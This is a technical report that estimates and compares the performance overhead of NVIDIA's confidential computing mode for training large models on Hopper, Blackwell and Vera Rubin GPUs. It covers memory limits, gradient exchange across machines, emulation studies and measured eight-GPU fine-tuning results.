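NVIDIA announced this feature in January 2026 and expected partners to offer the racks in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Production followed roughly on schedule. NVIDIA later reported that Taiwanese server makers were mass-producing and shipping the racks, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* again listed rack-scale protection among their features.

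The hardware has therefore shipped, but it is less clear how many customers can use the protection yet. NVIDIA's general product page names Rubin as a supported platform, but the release notes for Confidential Containers do not list it, even in version 1.1.0. The CPUs and GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack are connected by a version of NVLink instead of PCIe, so copies between them could be much faster than on an HGX machine. NVIDIA claims nearly the same speed as without encryption, but gives no training results, and no one else appears to have measured confidential training on the rack.

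Blackwell racks do not offer the same protection. The GB200 NVL72 also joins 72 GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say that CC mode on Hopper and Blackwell needs a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and the rack's NVIDIA Grace CPUs have neither.

Another option, Confidential Bare Metal, is for customers who rent whole machines and want to run them without a provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA introduced it on 21 October 2026 for developers of frontier models, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It could remove the part of the launch overhead that comes from calls to the hypervisor, but it is unknown whether it speeds up copies or links between machines.

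### What fits in one machine

Full training with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter, so dividing GPU memory by 16 gives an upper limit on model size, if the GPUs split the training state evenly and nothing moves to CPU memory. The limit is much higher for LoRA on a model quantized to four bits, or half a byte per weight. These limits are calculated from the 183 GB that Asad and Grunseid found usable on a B200 and the advertised memory of the other GPUs.

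| GPU | Memory | Full training, one GPU | Full training, eight GPUs | LoRA on four-bit weights, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion | 40 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8.8 billion | 70 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| B200 | 183 GB | 11.4 billion | 91 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| B300 | 288 GB | 18 billion | 144 billion | 4.6 trillion |

No run can reach these limits, because activations and communication buffers need memory too. A 70-billion-parameter model on eight B200s leaves 43 GB per GPU. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. If the program stores only the input of each layer and recomputes everything else during the backward pass, this takes

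80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 MB per token

The remaining 43 GB could then hold these inputs for about 33,000 tokens on each GPU, though the recomputation also needs some of that memory. That is enough for several long sequences, so full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model is realistic on eight B200s. Recomputation adds roughly one extra forward pass per step, which increases the arithmetic by about a third.

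Published runs on real confidential machines stay within the limits in the table. Verma and Drean fully fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter model on eight H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. Asad and Grunseid trained a dense 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s.

If Adam stores each running average in one byte instead of four, the total falls from 16 to 10 bytes per parameter, which raises the limit for eight B200s to 146 billion parameters, before counting activations. Offloading the optimizer to CPU memory raises the limit further but slows each training step.

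The last column of the table also ignores the LoRA matrices and the scaling factors that quantization needs. Even so, a trillion-parameter model takes about 500 GB at four bits per weight, which fits in the 640 GB of eight H100s. Verma and Drean mention working with a company called Workshop Labs on confidential post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model of about that size, on several Hopper GPUs. They don't describe the method. Full training with Adam would need 16 TB, far more than one Hopper machine has, so they must have updated only some of the weights or used a much more compact training state.

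### Training across two machines

GPUDirect RDMA normally lets a network card read gradients directly from GPU memory and send them to a GPU in another machine. The driver 580 notes list it as incompatible with CC mode, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on their B200 machine in 2026. The network card is outside the trust boundary, so a GPU can't send it unencrypted data.

No one appears to have published measurements of confidential training across several machines with real NVIDIA hardware. Asad and Grunseid describe the blocked path but did not measure transfers between machines. The overheads below are therefore calculated from copy speeds on single machines.

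Suppose that two machines with eight B200s each train a 70-billion-parameter model. Each machine holds the whole model, divided among its eight GPUs, and works on half of the batch. At the end of a step, the gradients travel like this:

1. The GPUs in each machine sum their gradients over NVLink. Each GPU keeps one-eighth of the result. With two-byte gradients, that is 140/8 = 17.5 GB.
2. Each GPU encrypts its part and copies it through the bounce buffer into the confidential VM, where the CPU decrypts it.
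3. The CPU encrypts the data again, this time for the network, and sends it to the other machine.
4. The other machine's CPU decrypts the data, encrypts it for the GPU and copies it through a second bounce buffer.
5. Each GPU adds the two sets of gradients and updates its part of the weights. The GPUs then share the new weights over NVLink.

Both machines send and receive at the same time. The calculation assumes that each GPU has a 400 Gb/s network card, which carries 50 GB/s in each direction. It also assumes that one CPU core per GPU encrypts network traffic at the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured.

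| Part of the route | Without CC mode | In CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to CPU | Not needed | 1.6 s |
| Encryption for the network | Not counted | 1.3 s |
| Network transfer | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |
| Decryption after the network | Not counted | 1.3 s |
| CPU to GPU | Not needed | 1.8 s |
| Total if each part waits for the last | 0.35 s | 6.3 s |

Good software would cut the gradients into pieces and work on several parts of the route at once. The two copies to and from the GPU probably can't overlap fully, since they share one encrypted session, so each exchange would still take about 3.4 seconds. The effect on the whole run depends on how many tokens the machines process between exchanges. The next table assumes 600 trillion operations per second on each GPU and no overlap between the exchange and the arithmetic.

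| Tokens per step, both machines | Arithmetic | Step-time increase, 3.4 s exchange | Step-time increase, 6.3 s exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 5.7 s | 50% | 97% |
| 1,048,576 | 46 s | 7% | 13% |
| 4,194,304 | 184 s | 2% | 3% |

These increases cover only the exchange between machines. Slower kernel launches and encrypted NVLink would add to them. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass would reduce them. In the first row, the backward pass takes about 3.8 of the 5.7 seconds, so most of a 3.4-second exchange could run during it. But existing programs may not get this overlap if their data copies block other work.

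The largest uncertainty is whether a confidential VM can send and receive 50 GB/s for each of eight GPUs when the network traffic has to pass through a separate bounce buffer. Nobody appears to have shown that it can. If it can't, the exchange will take longer than 6.3 seconds. CC mode matters less on a slower network. With a single 100 Gb/s card per machine, sending 140 GB takes 11 seconds in either mode, and the other steps could largely overlap with the transfer.

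Customers can also reduce the amount of data that crosses the network:

- **LoRA.** A 70-billion-parameter model with about 200 million trained weights has 0.4 GB of gradients, or 50 MB per GPU. Copying them takes about 5 milliseconds in each direction at 10 GB/s. If the model fits in each machine, LoRA across several machines should cost very little more in CC mode than without it.
- **Pipeline parallelism.** The first machine holds the first half of the layers and the second machine holds the rest, so only the activations at the boundary and their gradients cross the network. For Llama 3.3 70B and 131,072 tokens, that is 2.1 GB in each direction, compared with 140 GB for data parallelism. The traffic grows with the batch, but stays smaller up to about 8.5 million tokens per step. The program has to divide each batch into small parts to keep both machines busy, and some waiting remains.
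- **Fewer exchanges.** With gradient accumulation, the machines can process several small batches before they exchange gradients once.

Sharding the weights across both machines halves the memory each GPU needs for training state, but it increases traffic because the machines have to send each other weights in both the forward and backward passes. Even if each machine fetches a missing weight only once per pass, the total rises from 17.5 to about 26 GB per GPU in each direction. Gradient accumulation increases the traffic further because the machines have to resend the weights for every small batch.

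When training spans two machines, each confidential VM should also check the other's attestation before they share a network key. Otherwise, an operator could connect an unprotected machine and receive the gradients.

### What TDISP would change

TDISP lets a confidential VM add a device such as a GPU to its trusted environment. Once the VM has checked the device's identity and accepted it, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. A related standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware so that the CPU doesn't have to.

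TDISP should bring large copies close to their normal speed of about 50 GB/s, so loading images, saving checkpoints and offloading an optimizer would take less time. Kernel launches should also get faster to the extent that bounce buffers slow them down, but no published test shows by how much. TDISP would not restore multicast on Blackwell, because it covers PCIe devices and leaves the NVLink switches outside the trust boundary.

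For training across machines, the network card needs TDISP as well. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become possible inside the trust boundary on a platform that supports both the GPU and the network card. The network card would then handle plaintext gradients, so it would have to encrypt them before they left the machine. If it could do this at full speed, the exchange in the two-machine example would take about 0.35 seconds instead of 3.4 to 6.3 seconds.

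Support for direct access is still incomplete. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware, but Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper describes direct access as an existing option in some passages and a future one in another. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list only bounce-buffer modes. In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in the Linux kernel and elsewhere. A month later, NVIDIA still listed slower copies to the GPU as a drawback of CC mode.

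No later release or test appears to show a confidential VM using both a GPU and a network card through TDISP. A provider would need compatible CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU would have to let encrypted traffic through. Until a provider can demonstrate this setup on its own machines, customers should plan for the overhead of bounce buffers.

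## What did emulation predict for gradient exchange between GPUs?

Lee and colleagues (January 2025, revised August 2025) predicted that encrypting the gradients that GPUs exchange would make training steps 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. No public driver supported the set-up, so they wrote the encryption code themselves. Current GPUs either encrypt NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware or don't encrypt it at all, so these figures far exceed the real overhead of CC mode. The study is more useful for showing that the number of exchanges mattered more than their size.

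### Ring all-reduce with three GPUs

Lee and colleagues mainly studied data parallelism. By default, NVIDIA's NCCL library sums the gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends data only to the next GPU in the ring.

Suppose three GPUs each cut their gradients into three pieces, a, b and c. GPU 0 holds a0, b0 and c0, GPU 1 holds a1, b1 and c1, and GPU 2 holds a2, b2 and c2. The GPUs need the sums A = a0 + a1 + a2, B = b0 + b1 + b2 and C = c0 + c1 + c2.

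| Step | GPU 0 sends to GPU 1 | GPU 1 sends to GPU 2 | GPU 2 sends to GPU 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a0 | b1 | c2 |
| 2 | c2 + c0 | a0 + a1 | b1 + b2 |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | A | B | C |

In steps 1 and 2, the scatter-reduce phase, each GPU adds its own version of a piece to the one it receives. After step 2, GPU 0 has the finished sum B, GPU 1 has C and GPU 2 has A. In steps 3 and 4, the all-gather phase, the GPUs pass these sums around until every GPU has all three.

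If the links are untrusted, the sender has to encrypt every piece in the table and the receiver has to decrypt it. In step 4, GPU 0 only passes A along, but it still has to decrypt A and encrypt it again for GPU 1.

### Counting the encryption work

With n GPUs, the scatter-reduce phase takes n − 1 steps and the all-gather phase takes another n − 1. In each step, a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. Each GPU therefore performs

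2 × 2(n − 1) = 4(n − 1)

cryptographic operations per all-reduce, counting the tag as part of each operation. If a training step contains k all-reduces, the total is

4k(n − 1)

PyTorch usually runs several all-reduces in a training step because it starts exchanging gradients before the backward pass finishes. It collects gradients in buckets, with a default limit of 25 MB, and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so larger models need more all-reduces per step.

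| Model | All-reduces per step (k) | Operations, two GPUs | Operations, four GPUs | Operations, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 2 | 8 | 24 | 56 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| BERT-Large | 38 | 152 | 456 | 1,064 |
| GPT-2 XL | 142 | 568 | 1,704 | 3,976 |

For ResNet-50 on four GPUs, the calculation is 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. For GPT-2 XL, it is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704.

As GPUs are added, the number of bytes each one sends grows much more slowly than the number of operations. For gradients of size S, each GPU sends S on two GPUs, 1.5 S on four and 1.75 S on eight, because the pieces get smaller as the ring gets longer. Going from two GPUs to eight takes seven times as many operations but sends only 75% more data per GPU. If encryption time depended mainly on bytes, a longer ring would add little time.

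### The emulated runs

Lee and colleagues used OpenSSL for encryption on the CPU and their own CUDA kernels for encryption and decryption on the GPUs. They borrowed Fastrack's method of giving each message several authentication tags. They used more tags than Fastrack because far more data moves between GPUs than from the CPU to a GPU.

They trained seven models:

| Model | Type | Dataset | Examples per GPU |
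|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Graph network | OGBN-Products | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | Image recognition | ImageNet | 1,024 |
| BERT-Base and BERT-Large | Text encoder | GLUE | 128 |
| GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL | Text generation | CrowS-Pairs | 1 |

The number of examples per GPU stayed the same regardless of the number of GPUs. The next table gives the time per step with encryption, relative to the time without it on the same number of GPUs.

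| GPUs | GraphSAGE | GPT-2 XL | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 times as long | Not given | Not given |
| 4 | 1.85 times as long | 41.6 times as long | 8.68 times as long |
| 8 | Not given | 81.8 times as long | 11.7 times as long |

GraphSAGE, which did only two all-reduces per step, slowed down least. With two GPUs, GPT-2 Large slowed down most, taking 16.78 times as long per step as normal, and encryption took up more than 93% of the time for both GPT-2 models. The image and BERT models had fewer gradients to exchange and did more arithmetic per step, so they spent a much larger share of their time on training itself.

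The average slowdown of 8.68 can't be an ordinary mean. The paper reports 42.36 for GPT-2 Large with four GPUs and 41.64 for GPT-2 XL, although it calls the second figure the maximum. Those two models alone would push the mean of all seven above 12. The average could be a geometric mean if the four image and BERT models slowed down by a factor of about six, so it probably describes a typical model better than it describes GPT-2.

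With encryption, training steps for the GPT-2 models took 2.9 times as long on four GPUs as on two, and 6.6 times as long on eight. The number of operations rose by similar factors, 3 and 7, while the number of bytes rose by only 50% and 75%. Each operation must therefore have taken nearly the same time, even though it handled less data.

Without encryption, the all-reduces took up at most 2.6% of the time of GPT-2 XL's backward pass, so they could run in the background. With encryption, they took far longer than the computation that normally runs alongside them.

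### Larger buckets

A program can reduce the number of all-reduces by raising PyTorch's bucket limit, a setting called bucket_cap_mb. For GPT-2 XL, Lee and colleagues cut the number of all-reduces per step from 145 to 9. (Their operation count uses 142, a small difference that they don't explain.)

The structure of GPT-2 XL also gives 145. Each of its 48 layers has about 123 MB of gradients in FP32. PyTorch never splits the gradient of a single matrix between buckets, and the largest matrices take up 41 MB each, so a layer fills three buckets of 41 MB. One more bucket holds the gradients of the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers:

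48 × 3 + 1 = 145

The model's gradients total about 6.2 GB, so the nine all-reduces average nearly 700 MB each. Raising the limit from 25 to 35 MB would therefore change nothing for this model.

In Lee and colleagues' measurements, one of the nine large all-reduces cost 1.60 times as much as one of the 145 small ones. The total cost of encryption relative to the default is then

9 × 1.60 / 145 = 0.099

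This confirms the reported 90% saving, but the sizes are inconsistent. The paper gives 430 MB as the size of the large all-reduces, and nine of those add up to 3.9 GB, well short of 6.2 GB. If 430 MB is instead the size at which the cost was measured, a 700 MB all-reduce would cost about twice as much as a small one, assuming the extra cost grows steadily with size. The saving would then be 88%, so the error makes little difference.

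The remaining slowdown is less certain. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL with the best bucket size still took about three times as long as without encryption on four GPUs, and 1.62 times as long on two. But a 90% cut in the original overhead would leave steps about five times as long on four GPUs:

1 + 0.099 × 40.6 = 5.0

The paper also reports that larger buckets reduced the overhead by a factor of 7.31, which would leave steps about six and a half times as long as normal. That factor may be an average over several models. Larger buckets clearly helped a lot in the emulation, but steps could still take anywhere from three to six and a half times as long as normal.

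Larger buckets delay the first all-reduce, because more gradients have to be ready before it starts, and leave less computation to overlap with the last one. They also take up GPU memory. These drawbacks are why buckets are kept fairly small in ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues also tested sharded training. On two GPUs, encryption added 21% overhead, far less than in most of their data-parallel runs. Sharding normally sends 1.5 times as much data as data parallelism, because it collects the weights twice per step and then distributes the gradients. The lower overhead must therefore come from larger or fewer exchanges, or from more arithmetic per step. Sharding frees memory, which makes larger batches possible.

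### A simulation with encryption hardware

Encryption between GPUs appears to add much less overhead if the GPUs have hardware for it. *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) simulated GPUs with built-in AES-GCM engines that prepare the AES keystream before the data arrives, as Fastrack does.

Na and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the chip's limited space for prepared keystream. One gives every pair of GPUs a fixed share, another keeps keystream for recent partners, and their own design moves space to the busiest connections. Their design also sends one authentication tag for every 16 blocks of data instead of one per block.

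| GPUs | Fixed shares | Recent partners | Na and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.5% longer | 16.3% longer | 7.9% longer |
| 8 | 29.3% longer | 21.4% longer | 12.2% longer |
| 16 | 32.1% longer | 27.8% longer | 14.6% longer |

When Na and colleagues made the encryption engines four times as fast, the slowdown with fixed shares on four GPUs fell only from 19.5% to 17.3%. Much of the remaining overhead came from the tags, counters and acknowledgements sent with the data, which increased traffic between processors by 36.5%.

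These percentages are not forecasts for training. The simulation modelled an older AMD GPU and ran 17 general programs, such as matrix calculations and Fourier transforms, none of which trains a large model. The simulated GPUs also read one another's memory in 64-byte blocks, so the tags and counters were large compared with the data. An all-reduce sends much longer messages. Still, hardware encryption made the average program on eight GPUs take only 12% to 29% longer, whereas the software encryption studied by Lee and colleagues made the average training step 11.7 times as long.

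### What applies to real GPUs

Lee and colleagues compared their emulation with NVIDIA's real CC mode only for copies between the CPU and a single GPU. They had no real system to compare with for communication between GPUs, which causes nearly all of the predicted slowdown.

NVIDIA never added the emulated encrypted exchange to Hopper. In the design that Gu and colleagues describe, each pair of GPUs would share a key, and the sender would encrypt its data into a small unprotected area of GPU memory. The receiver would copy the data and decrypt it into protected memory. NVIDIA instead released Protected PCIe mode, which leaves NVLink unencrypted. The idea that Hopper encrypts NVLink slowly has nevertheless spread. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user asks about the "huge overheads" of NVLink encryption on Hopper and learns that Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt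 NVLink.

In their August revision, Lee and colleagues defend their set-up by arguing that Protected PCIe requires trusting the NVLink connections and works only with a fixed group of eight GPUs. Both points are fair for a customer who fears physical probes or can afford only two GPUs. But Blackwell now encrypts NVLink in hardware, so the strict threat model no longer requires encryption kernels on the GPU.

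A rough calculation suggests that the emulated encryption handled at most 23 GB/s, while NVLink on an H100 carries about 450 GB/s in each direction. The fastest of the seven models took 20 ms per step on two GPUs without encryption. If an unencrypted step of GPT-2 XL took at least that long on four GPUs, encryption added at least 40.6 × 20 = 812 ms. Spread over 1,704 operations, that is about 0.48 ms for each 11 MB piece, which gives the limit of 23 GB/s.

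Verma and Drean measured the exchange itself on real machines. On B300s, CC mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange, while large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth. Applying these results to GPT-2 XL on four GPUs gives the following estimate:

- The fixed delay for 145 all-reduces comes to at most 2.2 ms per step.
- Each GPU sends 1.5 × 6.2 = 9.3 GB. At an assumed 400 GB/s, this takes 23 ms without CC mode and about 3 ms longer with it.

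The total of about 5 ms is less than a hundredth of the 812 ms in the emulation, even without any overlap with computation. The estimate leaves out slower kernel launches and the loss of multicast, which also affect real runs. The complete training runs of Verma and Drean and of Asad and Grunseid on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 50%, far less than a factor of 8 or 80.

The GPT-2 results are also extreme because each GPU processed only one example before exchanging 6.2 GB of gradients. The examples came from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of short sentences, so each was probably only a few dozen tokens. Real training usually processes thousands of tokens per GPU between exchanges. The amount of gradient data doesn't depend on batch size, so a larger batch would have added computation without adding encryption, which would have reduced the relative overhead.

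Gradient accumulation does this without using much more memory, as long as the program waits until the last small batch before exchanging gradients. If m small batches take m times as long as one, the relative step time on four GPUs becomes

1 + 40.6/m

| Small batches per exchange | GPT-2 XL step time with emulated encryption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 times as long |
| 8 | 6.1 times as long |
| 32 | 2.3 times as long |
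| 128 | 1.3 times as long |

A more realistic amount of computation per exchange would therefore remove most of the slowdown, even with the slow software encryption. Runs that exchange many gradients after little computation should have the largest overhead on real hardware too.

The steep rise with the number of GPUs is less likely to carry over to Protected PCIe or Blackwell. In the emulation, it came from the time the encryption kernels took at each step around the ring. Protected PCIe doesn't run such kernels between GPUs, and Blackwell's encryption hardware runs at close to the speed of the link. If the overhead depends mainly on the number of bytes sent, going from four to eight GPUs raises it by about 17% instead of more than doubling it.

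Of Lee and colleagues' findings, the one with the best support from real hardware is that the number of exchanges matters, although encryption is not the main reason. Verma and Drean found that each exchange has a fixed delay of 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, which send NVLink traffic in plaintext, and that the delay is nearly the same on B300s. They attribute it to work that the GPU's firmware does to set up each operation in CC mode. An emulation that adds only encryption could not have included this delay.

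Larger buckets should therefore still help in CC mode, but much less than in the emulation. Cutting GPT-2 XL's all-reduces from 145 to 9 would avoid 136 fixed delays, or about 1.4 to 2 ms per step. That could be worthwhile if steps are very short. For steps of several seconds, it makes almost no difference, and the lost overlap between communication and computation could easily add more time than the larger buckets save.

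## What has been measured on real eight-GPU machines?

Two companies published training times from eight-GPU confidential machines in 2026. In their seven comparisons, CC mode made a training step 11% to 48% longer, far less than the 11.7-fold slowdown found in emulation with eight GPUs. LoRA slowed down most. The companies disagree about the cause. Confidential.ai blames the encryption of traffic between GPUs, but Tinfoil found large slowdowns even on H200s, which don't encrypt that traffic.

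### The seven comparisons

Verma and Drean published their results in June 2026 for Tinfoil, which runs AI models for customers inside confidential VMs. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. Their confidential VMs used Intel TDX and 128 virtual CPUs, with NVIDIA driver 595.71.05, PyTorch 2.11 and NCCL 2.28.9. They trained the models with NeMo AutoModel 0.5.0, an NVIDIA package that works with the Transformers library.

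Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. The listing of their August 2026 paper also names Daniyal Khan as an author. They trained on eight B200s with Intel TDX, using Megatron-core and Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's libraries for large training runs. They split a dense model with 41 billion parameters across all eight GPUs by tensor parallelism. They ran it in bf16, a two-byte number format, and again with some of the arithmetic in FP8, a one-byte format. They also trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters with expert parallelism.

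Tinfoil reported throughput and Confidential.ai reported step times. The table converts both to the same measures.

| Run | GPUs | Throughput loss | Step-time increase | Length of a seven-day run in CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 32.3% | 47.7% | 10.3 days |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 18.0% | 22.0% | 8.5 days |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 29.7% | 42.2% | 10.0 days |
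| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 21.0% | 26.6% | 8.9 days |
| Dense 41B, bf16 (13.95 to 15.8 s) | B200 | 11.7% | 13.3% | 7.9 days |
| Dense 41B, FP8 (14.5 to 18.0 s) | B200 | 19.4% | 24.1% | 8.7 days |
| Mixture-of-experts 43B (2.16 to 2.40 s) | B200 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 7.8 days |

Neither data set shows how much the results vary from run to run. Verma and Drean made one run per mode and took the median throughput, typically over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. Asad and Grunseid don't say how often they repeated their training runs. In their inference tests, single runs varied by about two percentage points in either direction. If training varied as much, the difference between 13.3% and 11.1% could be due to chance, but the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is too large for that.

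Both companies sell confidential AI services, so both benefit if customers believe the overhead is small. They still reported overheads above 10% in every training run. The larger weakness is that no outside group appears to have repeated either set of measurements.

Tinfoil's overheads for full fine-tuning are about twice as high as Confidential.ai's bf16 result, most likely because Tinfoil's runs did less arithmetic in each step. In each step of the bf16 run without CC mode, each B200 performed 627 trillion operations per second for 13.95 seconds. At six operations per parameter for each token, eight GPUs could process roughly 280,000 tokens in that time. Tinfoil names its training recipes but doesn't give a batch size or sequence length. Its Llama recipes are for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, so their steps probably contained far fewer tokens.

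The software may also affect the overhead, because Megatron-core and Transformer Engine combine many small operations into larger kernels, which reduces the number of launches. The two data sets therefore don't show that a B300 has a higher overhead than a B200 on the same job.

Verma and Drean conclude that CC mode adds more overhead on Blackwell than on Hopper, but they base this mainly on inference and small tests. In their training runs, full fine-tuning had more overhead on the Blackwell B300s, while LoRA had more on the Hopper H200s. The Blackwell machine also trained a model more than twice as large, which should have lowered its overhead, so these runs don't settle the comparison.

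### Why LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning

A LoRA step does about a third less arithmetic than a step of full fine-tuning, but the CPU still has to launch kernels for every layer and coordinate the GPUs. Verma and Drean argue that CC mode adds overhead outside the arithmetic in each step, and that this overhead is a larger share of a LoRA step because there is less arithmetic.

If this were the whole explanation, CC mode would add the same number of seconds to a full fine-tuning step as to a LoRA step. A rough check sets the length of a full fine-tuning step without CC mode to 1 and that of a LoRA step to 0.67. This assumes that both use the same batch size and that step length depends mainly on arithmetic.

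| Model and method | Step without CC mode | Time that CC mode adds | Step in CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Llama, LoRA | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The Llama results fit the explanation well, because CC mode adds almost the same time to the LoRA step as to the full one. With Gemma, it adds about 45% more time to the LoRA step than to the full one, so a shorter step can't be the only reason.

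LoRA also launches extra kernels, because each adapted matrix needs two more small multiplications in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. If LoRA adapts seven matrices in each of 80 layers, that makes 7 × 6 × 80 = 3,360 additional launches per batch. CC mode added 18.6 microseconds to each launch on the B300, so it could add as much as 62 ms per batch through these launches. The small multiplications finish quickly, so the CPU has little time to prepare the next launch. It is unclear why this would affect Gemma more than Llama. The recipes may use different batch sizes for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and with only one run per mode, some of the difference may be chance.

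LoRA's larger slowdown is also evidence against gradient exchange as the main cause. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 350 times as much gradient data as LoRA with 200 million trained weights, so LoRA should have slowed down less if exchanging gradients caused most of the slowdown. The GPUs may still have exchanged weights or activations in both cases, depending on how the recipes divided the work.

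LoRA is still faster than full fine-tuning in CC mode, but by a smaller margin. Under the assumptions in the table, LoRA shortens a training step by 33% when CC mode is off, and by 19% for Gemma and 25% for Llama when it is on. CC mode doesn't change LoRA's savings in memory and checkpoint size.

### NVLink by itself

Both companies also timed transfers between GPUs without running a model. Asad and Grunseid used four B200s attached to the same CPU socket. Some of their transfers used the GPU's copy engines, which are dedicated hardware for moving data, and others used the GPU cores that also do the arithmetic.

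| Measurement on four B200s | Without CC mode | In CC mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by processor cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by processor cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
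| Delay of a small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

An all-to-all is the collective that mixture-of-experts models use to send tokens to their experts and back. The paper gives a 10% loss for both collectives, but the speeds it reports work out to losses of 16% and 13%.

The figures in the first four rows are higher than any single NVLink connection can carry. They are probably sums over the 12 possible sender-receiver pairs among four GPUs, which would make the copy-engine reads about 764 GB/s per pair without CC mode and 673 GB/s with it. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in one confidential VM, but had no result without CC mode for comparison.

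The all-reduce is much slower than the direct copies, which suggests that the test's messages were too small to use the links' full bandwidth or that NCCL was not well tuned for the test. The 16% loss may therefore come from both slower data transfer and a fixed delay per operation.

Verma and Drean separated the two costs:

| Measurement | B300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic in CC mode | Encrypted | Plaintext |
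| Bandwidth that large transfers kept | 89% | 94% |
| Added delay per exchange, up to 1 MB | 10–15 microseconds | 9–13 microseconds |

On the B200, a small write took 10.8 microseconds longer in CC mode, which is consistent with this delay. The similar delays on H200s and B300s suggest that the cause is the GPU's firmware rather than link encryption, though Verma and Drean can't inspect the firmware to confirm it.

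These overheads are small compared with the slowdown from losing NVLink. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink on a confidential machine, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network protocol and ran at about 10 MB/s. At that speed, sending the 14 GB of gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 23 minutes. If a confidential run is hundreds of times slower than expected, the customer should first check that NVLink is active inside the VM.

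### Does encryption explain the slowdown on B200s?

Asad and Grunseid write that the training overhead "is entirely encrypted collective communication", and that matrix multiplication and GPU memory run at normal speed. Their measurements don't support such a strong claim.

When the speed of an all-reduce falls from 185 to 156 GB/s, it takes 18.6% longer. The bf16 training step became 13.3% longer. If slower all-reduces caused all of this, then

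share of the step spent on all-reduces × 18.6% = 13.3%

The share would have to be 71%, with no arithmetic running at the same time, which would leave 4.0 of the step's 13.95 seconds for everything else. Each GPU averaged 627 trillion operations per second over the whole step, or about 8,750 trillion in total. To fit them into 4.0 seconds, it would have had to perform nearly 2,200 trillion per second. Yin and Wang reached 1,574 trillion per second on a B300 with a large bf16 matrix multiplication and nothing else to slow it down.

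The paper's own figure of a 10% loss makes the claim harder to sustain. An all-reduce would then take 11% longer, so even a step made up entirely of all-reduces couldn't slow down by 13.3%. For the claim to hold in the mixture-of-experts run, all-to-all exchanges would need to take up about 76% of the step.

The H200 results are independent evidence that NVLink encryption isn't the only significant source of overhead, because these GPUs don't encrypt NVLink. Full fine-tuning still took 22% longer in confidential computing mode, and LoRA took 48% longer. Large transfers kept 94% of their bandwidth, and that loss would lengthen a step by at most 6.4% even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate.

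#### An estimate for the B200 run

CC mode added 1.85 seconds to the bf16 step. A rough model can show where they may have gone. A network with 50 layers and a width of 8,192 numbers per token has about 40 billion weights, close to the model that Asad and Grunseid trained. Tensor parallelism needs about four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For 280,000 tokens in two-byte numbers, they cover

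50 × 4 × 280,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 917 GB

The following estimates assume that the GPUs wait for every all-reduce.

| Possible cause | Estimated share of the 1.85 s | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bandwidth | 0.3–0.9 s | All-reduces run at between 185 GB/s and the full speed of the links |
| Lost multicast | 0.75 s | The run without CC mode used multicast, at full link speed |
| Fixed delay per all-reduce | 0.1–0.2 s | The program processes about 4,096 tokens at a time |
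| Slower kernel launches | Unknown | Depends on how many launches the GPU has to wait for |

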